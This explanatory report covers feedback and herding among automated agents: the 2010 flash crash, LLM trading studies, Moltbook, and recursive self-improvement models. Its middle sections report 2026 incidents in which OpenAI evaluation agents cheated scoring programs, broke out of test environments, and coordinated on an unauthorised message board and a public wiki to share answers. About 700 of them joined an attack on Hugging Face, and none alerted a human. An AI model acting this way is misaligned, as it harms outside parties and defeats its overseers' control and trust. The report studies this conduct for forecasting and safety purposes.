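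## Trading programs and the crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs have reacted to one another in real markets for much longer than LLM agents have, and one of their failures, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, is unusually well documented. That afternoon, the main US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

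Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staff published the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the summary.

### From the sale to the recovery

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buy-side depth, the total value of orders waiting to buy E-minis, had fallen to $2.65 billion from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. When depth is lower, a sale of a given size pushes the price down further.

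The regulators' staff reconstructed what followed:

- **2:32:** A mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. Its program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts.
- **2:41 to 2:44:** The high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce this holding. The price falls 3% in four minutes.
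- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** They trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%, and depth drops below 1% of its morning level.
- **2:45:28:** The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to rise.
- **2:51:** The fund's program finishes selling.
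- **3:08:** The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop.

The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The size and speed of the sale can't explain the fall on their own. The fall also depended on how many others were willing to buy.

Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many firms' programs had built-in pauses that stopped them trading after sharp price moves, and some firms then withdrew from the market. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but not those at less extreme prices, so investors who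 had sold at a 50% loss got nothing back. The crash had little lasting effect on the indices, which makes it a poor example of path dependence.

It is harder to say whether the crash was a jump, because that requires the price to have held under slightly different conditions. The same fund had carried out a sale at least as large within the previous year, but under very different conditions, since it took over five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts and used programs that took account of price. The five-second pause is better evidence, because it was a small intervention and came just before the recovery. However, the price might have turned without it, and there is no way to test this.

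### Programs that behaved as usual

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) covers every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May. It classifies over 15,000 accounts by trading pattern. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold all day on 3 to 5 May without building up large holdings. The 16 busiest of these were the high-frequency traders, and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, were market makers.

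On all four days, the high-frequency traders' combined holding stayed within about 4,000 contracts and the market makers' within 1,500. During the crash, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. To absorb that excess, the high-frequency traders and market makers would have had to hold several times as much as their largest holdings on those days. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to profit from the difference in price between the contracts and the shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

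Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how the intermediaries' holdings changed with the price from second to second. This relationship changed for market makers during the crash, but showed almost no significant change for high-frequency traders while the price was falling. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders already tended to sell just before the price dropped. They made 34% of all sales that filled a waiting buy order, but 55% of such sales in the last 100 contracts before the best available price fell.

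A developer who compared these programs' trading rules before and during the crash might therefore have found nothing wrong. The programs' usual behaviour had different consequences in a market with few other buyers. The records contain only completed trades, however, so they can't show which traders cancelled their orders or stopped placing new ones.

### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit" and also pointed to bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers. Press reports named the fund company Waddell & Reed as the seller, and the company said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

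Kirilenko and colleagues changed how they described high-frequency traders' role in the crash. They wrote in a 2011 draft that the traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, and in a 2014 draft that the traders did not cause it but contributed to it. In the published abstract, they say only that the traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

Accounts of the fund's sale differ. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately. If so, the fund waited for buyers rather than pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They suggest that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and a separate fund tracking the same index may have broken down. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London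 trader, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016.

Several of these explanations could be true together, because what triggered the crash is a separate question from why the market was vulnerable to it. If the market was close to a threshold, another large sale might have set off a similar fall. A forecaster may be able to measure that vulnerability without knowing who will sell next.

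### When a fall in price feeds on itself

A small invented example shows where such a threshold comes from. Let d be the number of contracts that it takes to push the price down by one point, and let s be the number that other traders sell in response to each point of decline. They may sell to limit their losses or because they have borrowed money and must repay it. Each contract sold lowers the price by 1/d points and so triggers s/d further sales. An initial sale of Q contracts leads to a total fall of

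Q/d × (1 + s/d + (s/d)² + …) = Q/(d − s)

as long as s is smaller than d. If s/d is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and the fall continues until sellers run out, new buyers arrive or someone stops the trading. The ratio s/d works like R0 in an epidemic.

Suppose Q is 6,000 contracts and s is 400.

| Depth d | Fall from the first sale alone | Further sales per contract sold | Total fall |
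|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 0.40 | 10 points |
| 600 | 10 points | 0.67 | 30 points |
| 500 | 12 points | 0.80 | 60 points |
| 450 | 13 points | 0.89 | 120 points |
| 400 | 15 points | 1.00 | no limit |

The E-mini's depth had fallen by about 55% before the sale began. In the example, a decline of that size, from 1,000 to 450, makes the total fall twelve times as large. Near the threshold, small errors in measuring depth matter a great deal, because a drop from 500 to 450 doubles the total fall.

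Depth can also shrink during the fall as buyers withdraw. If it starts at 500 and loses 10% after each round, the price falls by 12 points, then 10.7, 10.5, 11.6 and 14.1. Someone watching only the first three rounds would think the selling was dying out.

The fund's program created a second feedback loop because it responded to trading volume. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, even though no lasting buyers had appeared. If each contract it sold changed hands five times within the next minute, the 9% rule would add 0.45 contracts for every one sold, and the extra selling would fade. If each changed hands twelve times, the rule would add 1.08, and the selling would accelerate until the order was complete.

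### Rebuilding the crash in a simulation

In *High-frequency financial market simulation and flash crash scenarios analysis* (2024), Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues built an agent-based simulation of the E-mini market that runs in one-millisecond steps. Several types of trader place orders in a simulated order book, which matches buyers with sellers as the real exchange does. The researchers calibrated the traders' rules so that the simulated prices had the same statistical properties as real ones. When they added a seller that imitated the fund's program, the simulated market crashed in a way consistent with the historical crash.

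Across many runs of the simulation, the depth of the crash depended on the share of volume that the program aimed to sell, the largest holding that market makers would accept and how often long-term investors traded. Such experiments are useful to funds and exchanges. A fund, for example, could have compared targets of 9% and 3% of volume, or tested the effect of adding a price limit. *Agent-based modeling and simulation for economic markets* (Jamali and Lazarova-Molnar, 2026) reviews more than 120 studies and also recommends such models for exploring what would happen under different conditions.

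However, the simulation shows only how the market reacts once the large sale has begun. The probability of a crash in a given year also depends on how often such sales occur and how thin the market is at the time. In the 12 months before the crash, there were only two single-day sales in the E-mini market that were at least as large, and neither led to a flash crash. By the method used for the simulated towns, two sales without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to 78% per sale.

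Some models also used data from the crash itself. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) adapts a model by Paddrik and colleagues whose traders follow patterns that Kirilenko's team observed on 6 May. The adapted version gives traders in distress a larger role and links them to funds that may have to sell their holdings. Such a model can help explain the crash, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the crash on 5 May.

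In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), high-frequency traders cause flash crashes in a simulated market by leaving wide gaps between buying and selling prices and by selling at the same time as one another. When they cancel orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter. The crash frequency in such a model is only as reliable as the model's rules, and there is little evidence that this or other agent-based models make successful forecasts. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) examines how borrowing can start a liquidity crisis from within the market.

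### What averages would have shown

A simple aggregate model would have given little warning of the crash. Traders often estimate the effect of a large sale with the square-root law of market impact, which Axtell and Farmer discuss in their survey. In its simplest form, the expected fall in price is σ√(Q/V), where σ is the typical daily price movement, Q is the size of the sale and V is the daily volume.

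About 2.4 million E-minis changed hands per day on 3 to 5 May. If σ is 2%, a sale of 75,000 contracts should lower the price by about 0.35%. Volume on 6 May was more than twice as high, but doubling both volume and σ raises the estimate only to 0.5%, about a tenth of the actual fall between 2:41 and 2:45. The law describes the average effect of large sales, most of which don't set off a crash. Under the law, higher volume also means that the market can absorb more, but much of the volume that afternoon came from intermediaries reselling the same contracts.

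An aggregate model could do better with other inputs. The formula Q/(d − s) uses only totals, yet it has a threshold. A forecaster could have seen depth falling before 2:32, but would have had to guess s, because many traders' selling rules are private. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite Easley and colleagues, who found abnormal imbalances between buying and selling in the hours before the crash. To turn such a signal into a probability, a forecaster would need to know how often it appears on days without a crash.

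### Language models as traders

LLM agents can take on many of the same roles, and researchers have started to test them in simulated markets. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira instructed LLM agents to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers in a simulated stock market with a working order book. The agents mostly kept to their assigned strategies even when these lost money, and the market produced bubbles as well as periods when prices reacted too little to news. Prompts can therefore strongly influence how the market behaves. If many firms told their agents to sell after a fall, the agents would add to the selling pressure.

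Microsoft researchers studied shopping rather than share trading in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Agents acting for 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Businesses in such a market would have a reason to compete on response time, as high-frequency traders do. A forecaster would also need to know the order in which offers arrive, which a model of average prices and quality leaves out.

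Some evidence is reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve used language models as the traders in classic laboratory experiments where each trader receives a private signal about an asset and sees what earlier traders did. Unlike the agents in the song markets, the models relied mainly on their own signals, and they followed the crowd less than people had. They could still be led to herd when the prompt told them to maximise profit and following others was the best way to do so.

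Agents that don't copy one another can still act alike if they run on the same model and read the same news. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell ten contracts with equal probability. If their decisions are independent, the difference between purchases and sales has a standard deviation of about 320 contracts. If each pair of decisions has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 3,200. Testing the agents one at a time would show a 50% chance of selling in both cases.

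The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading more correlated. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act in the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding among trading agents in a scenario about electricity markets. These sources describe how a crisis could happen but don't establish how likely one is.

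### Limiting the size of a crash

The pause on 6 May came from a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The exchange had set it to trigger when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the E-mini more than six points, or about 0.6%, outside its recent range, so nobody had to forecast when a crash would start or who would cause it. During the pause, traders could place and cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the new opening price.

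In the earlier example, the price has fallen by 33 points after three rounds with shrinking depth, and traders are about to sell another 4,200 contracts. If buyers return during a pause and restore depth to 1,000, those sales lower the price by only seven more points. If depth stays the same, the price starts falling again as soon as trading resumes.

The effect of a pause also depends on who stops trading. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers of E-minis at the same time, but the pauses built into individual firms' programs removed many potential buyers of shares while other people's sell orders kept arriving, which made the second crisis worse. Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. It ended trading early on two of those days.

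After the crash, US regulators tested a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands, which prevent trades outside a set range but allow trades within it. Both rules slow a fall and give buyers time to return, but neither limits how far a share can fall in a day.

An operator of LLM agents could apply the same idea by capping the total its agents may sell or spend in a minute, and pausing them all when they reach the cap. The cap would have to cover the whole group, because 1,000 agents limited to ten contracts each can still sell 10,000 at once. The operator can base the cap on the loss it could bear, without knowing when the agents will reach it.

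## Two agent populations observed outside experiments

Regulators could reconstruct the 2010 crash because exchanges record every trade. In 2026, two populations of LLM agents also left detailed records. One was a group of OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation but found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other consists of agents that post on the social network Moltbook.

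### How OpenAI's isolated agents made contact

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

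ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to trick the scoring program, and some noticed signs of other agents while doing so. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were using a message board. That evening, an agent that didn't know about this board started a second one by asking for ideas about its own impossible task. Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

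This early growth would have been a poor predictor of later growth. The number of agents rose from one to 53 in three hours, and another 53-fold increase would have brought the total to about 2,800 after six hours, 37 times the actual number. Many of the later arrivals came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. An aggregate model of the board would therefore need the launch schedule as an input, since the agents' behaviour doesn't determine when new batches are launched.

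### Conventions on the board

Some conventions, such as a standard message prefix and labels for questions and answers, formed within hours, while others took days. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently independently. By 11 July, the second mailbox held 12 messages, and other agents were copying the practice. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages.

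The agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared work, with mixed success. One agent waited for objections before replacing a colleague's missing file. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied.

Agents on the board interacted very unevenly. A single agent sent about 20% of all work assignments on 9 July, though its share fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. A forecaster who assumed every agent had equal influence would have missed such hubs.

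### How participation in the attack grew

The agents became interested in Hugging Face as a possible source of information about the scoring program. At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from its servers, and another confirmed the discovery and posted it. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. New participation peaked between 08:00 and 09:00, when 100 agents joined.

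When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. About 500 of the board's 1,200 agents never took part, but at most 53 of those were in this group, and many of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack. METR describes one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another that limited its actions but continued. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

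METR's transcripts cover only agents that had contact with the board, so they can't show how these agents differed from the tens of thousands that never found it, or what share of all agents would have joined if all of them had found it.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR thinks some external process ended the runs, so the decline that followed is not evidence that such a group becomes less active on its own.

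### Did participation jump?

In the rise to 90%, each agent may have reacted separately to the same news, or agents may have joined because others had.

If every agent outside the attack has the same chance of joining in each hour, joining is fastest at the start and slows as the share still outside halves at regular intervals. If agents copy one another, as in the mean-field equation for a spreading habit, joining is fastest when half of them already take part. The busiest hour came three to four hours after the discovery, which fits copying better. However, agents may also have needed time to read the news or finish other work, and new batches were still arriving. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, so small differences in timing may not be reliable.

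The agents' own reasoning doesn't settle the question either. METR had an AI model classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but didn't check the results in detail. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 25 as acting on a direct assignment and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The shared interest in the scoring program suggests that the agents were responding to the same news. Yet one agent cited its peers' behavior as a reason to continue, writing "task impossible, peers doing it".

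As with the 2010 crash, even exact times couldn't establish a jump without a comparison case. If the discovery had come 21 hours later, most of the coordinators would have been gone, and the attack might have stayed small or never started. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A rerun is difficult because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

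### Warnings before the attack

A test of a single agent could reveal two of the tendencies behind the incident. Agents looked for ways to cheat when a task was impossible, and they accepted requests from strangers. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report doesn't establish whether earlier tests had shown either tendency. OpenAI says the agents ran with reduced safeguards, so tests of the public version of a model might also have been misleading.

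The documented warnings came from earlier groups of agents. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments.

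One of these episodes had something close to a second run. Agents were using a message board on 26 June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July. New agents, starting without the old messages, had another board within about 20 hours of the first runs in METR's data. A forecaster could reasonably have given a high probability to agents making contact again, but there is no comparable evidence for giving a high probability to an attack on a particular company. One of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

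### Activity on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site similar to Reddit that appeared in early 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in sub-forums on particular topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments.

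A few accounts produced much of this activity. Holtz found that participation followed a power law with an exponent of 1.70. On the usual definition, about two in ten agents that reach a given high level of activity also reach ten times that level. With an exponent below 2, the most active accounts dominate the average, which keeps rising as the sample grows. An aggregate model based on the average agent would therefore lack a stable value for that average.

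Agents rarely held conversations. Only 6.5% of comments received a reply, and 34% of messages were exact duplicates of widely used templates. If ideas spread between agents, they probably spread mainly through widely seen posts, since long exchanges were rare. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also found little back-and-forth in a larger set of 122,438 posts, and a network in which a few hubs had most of the links.

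The same study sorted the discussions into six themes. Consciousness and identity were the most prominent, and others included code and economic activity. Passaro and colleagues cite work describing Moltbook's communities as highly hierarchical. These findings describe existing communities. Forecasting which new sub-forum will grow would require knowing what its first members saw and which of them came back.

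### How much of Moltbook is human?

Humans may have taken part in the interactions, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that no human users do. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site, and a study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, on separating human influence from behaviour that emerges among agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about the validity of network analyses.

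People can also influence agents without taking over an account. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) concludes that the text in an agent's context largely shapes what it posts. The person running the agent may have written some of this text, including files that describe the agent's identity and how it should behave. It remains uncertain how much of the activity people directed.

The uncertainty matters because different causes can produce the same record. If 300 agents post the same slogan within a day, they may have copied it from one another, or their owners may have read the same article and told them to post it. Deleting the first post might have stopped the spread if the agents were copying, but not if they were following their owners' instructions. A forecaster who mistook such instructions for copying would overestimate how strongly agents influence one another, and might expect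 similar waves in a company whose agents have no such owners.

Shared instructions can be just as misleading. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) counts posts by at least two agents as a cascade if they share a phrase of two or more words, and treats the earliest post as the source. It then estimates how earlier exposure affects an agent's chance of adopting the phrase. But Holtz found the phrase "my human" in 9.4% of messages. The paper's rule would put all posts containing that phrase in a single cascade, even if many agents used it because of their instructions.

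### What a single history can support

The OpenAI agents are better evidence than Moltbook about how agents influence one another. They mostly ran on one model, many had the same goal, and METR could often trace a message to the agents that wrote and read it. The agents addressed about 25,000 messages to particular recipients. People set the tasks and launch times but did not run the board. Moltbook is more informative about open platforms, where agents have different owners and purposes.

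Neither case shows the range of possible outcomes, just as a single simulated town does not. The July incident also came to public attention because it caused harm. Researchers told METR that the models had created several improvised message boards since May. To estimate how often such a board leads to an attack, a forecaster would need to know about all the boards, including those where agents only exchanged hints.

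A single history can still contain smaller events that repeat. With the two mailboxes, for example, the same idea failed once and then spread. This may mean that a convention's success depends partly on chance, although the second agent may just have explained its idea better. With hundreds of such repeats, a forecaster could start to measure how much early events matter.

### A wiki with hundreds of small histories

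An earlier episode, from May and June 2026, provides those repetitions. Agents from OpenAI's evaluations found they could edit a small public wiki and used it to share answers to a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses 1,201 usernames and 679 task pages. The record contains every edit and the text on the page before it, so the researchers could compare what an agent wrote with what it could have seen.

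When agents chose a page, they mostly followed the wiki's list of recent edits. A page that filled a fifth of the last 100 lines attracted about a fifth of the choices. Earlier popularity helped a page little once it had dropped down the list. De Marzo and colleagues simulated this with a rule for how an agent chooses a page it hasn't written on before. The agent creates a page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks a random line from the last 100. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the actual wiki.

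Agents also copied wording. For 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round, the probability of writing form A was roughly

P = a + (1 − a − b) × s

where s is A's share of earlier uses on the page. The constants a and b are the probabilities of writing A when the page shows only the other form, and of writing the other form when it shows only A. They represent the agents' own habits.

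The sum of a and b determines how long an early lead lasts. It averaged 0.09 for terms that the agents had coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation. By the method used for the song markets, if the sum is 0.09, halving a lucky lead on one page takes about 2,200 times as many uses as the page already has. If the sum is 0.28, it takes only 12 times as many. Agents typically wrote on a page for only about an hour, so the first few uses of a coined term could determine which term the page kept.

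The pages ended up different from one another. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to agree than two uses on different pages, compared with 15 points in the simulation. These differences resemble those between parallel song markets, but they are weaker evidence of path dependence because the pages dealt with different tasks and agents could move between them.

### Copying or the same starting point?

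Agents that share a model and a prompt may also write alike without reading one another. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, examined this problem using a log of requests to the same wiki. The log shows that 1,034 of the 1,140 usernames involved in the coordination requested content before their first edit. It also contains 2,578 names that never saved an edit or opened the form for one. These names are useful for forecasting because a model of whether agents join needs data on those that looked and did nothing.

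Lütje then considered newcomers whose first page contained none of the shared coordination labels. Of those that later adopted a label, 40.2% had earlier requested another page containing one, compared with 31.7% of non-adopters. The other adopters, nearly 60%, had no such request on record and may have seen a label elsewhere or arrived at it from the same prompt. Lütje first interpreted the difference as transmission between agents but withdrew that claim. A request also doesn't prove that the page reached the agent or that the agent used it.

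These doubts also apply to De Marzo and colleagues' models. The models fit the record well, but copying may not be the only cause of the pattern.

### Testing a model on later data

De Marzo and colleagues fitted and checked their models on the same data. For usernames, they chose the rate of invention that best matched the number of distinct name pieces and the count of the most common one, so the close match on those two figures doesn't test the model. A stricter test would estimate the rates from the first few days, keep them fixed and forecast the remaining days.

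*HawkesLLM* (2026) does this for a series of titles about the Artemis II Moon mission. It uses a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The paper fits the model to the first 80% of the series and evaluates it on the last 20%. In the best fit to the full series, each event triggered about 1.05 others, so simulated activity would have grown without limit. The paper therefore used a slightly worse but stable fit, in which each event triggered 0.87 others.

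A similar test of the July incident would need five kinds of record for each agent:

- when it started and stopped
- what task and instructions it had
- which messages it read, and when
- what it did next, including nothing
- which events outside the group affected it, such as a restart

OpenAI holds much of this data, and Hugging Face has its own record of the attack, which contains over 17,000 events according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Researchers with access could fit a model to the agents' decisions up to 08:00 on 11 July and forecast how many would be taking part by 16:00. They could compare the model's error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that every agent on the board joins. For Moltbook, *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) cites a public archive that could support a similar test of posting activity, although separating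 the agents' activity from their owners' would require further records.

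## Models of AI deployment across a whole society

Forecasters cannot rerun a society, and most of the effects of AI on society that they want to predict have not happened yet. They therefore model how AI, research, the economy and public opinion might affect one another, estimate what they can from past data, and calculate what would follow. Economists mostly use aggregate models, which can treat the whole AI industry as a single actor. Other researchers model populations in which people and AI systems influence one another.

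### When AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether better AI could speed up AI research so much that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. The core of their model is a feedback loop between three quantities:

- Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power.
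- Capability, C, rises with algorithmic efficiency and with the computing power that goes into training.
- Research effort, R, combines human researchers, AI systems that do research and the computing power for experiments.

Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves efficiency faster. Against this, the easiest improvements run out. A common equation for such a process is

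dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

where λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Suppose staff and computing power stay fixed, and each 1% rise in A raises R by k%. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λk − (1 − φ)), so growth speeds up if

λ/(1 − φ) × k > 1.

The first factor is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second factor, k, depends on how much efficiency adds to capability and how much capability adds to research effort.

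The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, to measure capability. Multiplying A by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, each extra point must raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for progress to accelerate by itself. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9% for each of those 16 points. On these figures, the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.56.

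If λ is 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate by 64% at a value of 0.56 and raises it by 58% at a value of 1.2. The effect changes gradually across the threshold. The same gain makes growth about 5% slower at a value of 0.98 and 5% faster at 1.02. These two paths take much longer to separate completely.

Whether AI is below the threshold depends on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% figure exceeds. But the 9% figure assumes a fourfold gain in productivity, which they consider very likely too high and which covers only help with human tasks, one part of research. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over the same 16 points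 would be about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Early in the period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain came entirely in the last eight points, each of those points corresponds to a 17% gain. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

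These different answers reflect uncertain inputs rather than an outcome range, since repeated runs of the equations would be identical.

### Bottlenecks and money

A feedback loop in which AI makes AI training more efficient can accelerate progress at first and then weaken. Suppose training requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power by 45%, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total by just under 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve quickly at research tasks with easily checked answers while its effect on the wider economy grows slowly.

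Revenue from more capable AI can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the equations, within six years. This is consistent with the estimate of 0.56, because that estimate describes today's AI, while the simulation starts with software research already automated.

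*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models the effects of AI investment on the whole economy. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms. That determines which work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" it can supply for each. Output then rises, and part of it is reinvested in AI.

Tasks that AI can't do hold back this growth because the model treats tasks as complements. Suppose AI supplies unlimited digital workers for half of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The economy's combined labour input doubles if the displaced workers stay idle and quadruples if they all move to the remaining tasks. *GATE* allows only these two extremes, so a forecaster can use it to see how much labour input depends on retraining, but not to calculate a realistic case in between.

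### What changes when there are several labs

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner makes every investment decision for the benefit of the average consumer. Epoch AI acknowledges that this leaves out competition and strategy between AI companies. No company can race a rival or hold back a product. Cunningham and colleagues' model has no separate labs either, and AI agents don't meet, copy or deceive one another in either model.

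Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several research groups and defines a reproduction number for improvements that works like R0 in an epidemic. It compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles.

Suppose an improvement at either of two labs leads to another 0.7 times as large at the same lab and one 0.4 times as large at the other, which reads the first lab's papers and hires its staff. If the labs were isolated, each would have a reproduction number of 0.7 and improvements would die out. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so improvements grow by 10% per cycle.

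An aggregate model could include this effect if someone measured the 1.1 for the whole industry. A survey of one company's staff, like the one behind the 9% figure, can't show how much the company's improvements help its rivals. The algebra shows that labs can amplify one another's progress in this way, but whether they do depends on the size of the transfers between them, which Burtsev lists among the quantities researchers could measure.

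His model also limits the growth rate of the extra progress to at most ln(ℛ)/τ, however much a lab spends, where ℛ is the reproduction number and τ is the time an improvement takes to come back through the next model. With a six-month cycle, the extra progress takes at least 3.6 years to double if ℛ is 1.1, but could double every six months if ℛ is 2. Burtsev therefore warns that a loop just above the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress. The acceleration can also end if research becomes harder faster than AI improves it.

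### Opinion in a mixed population

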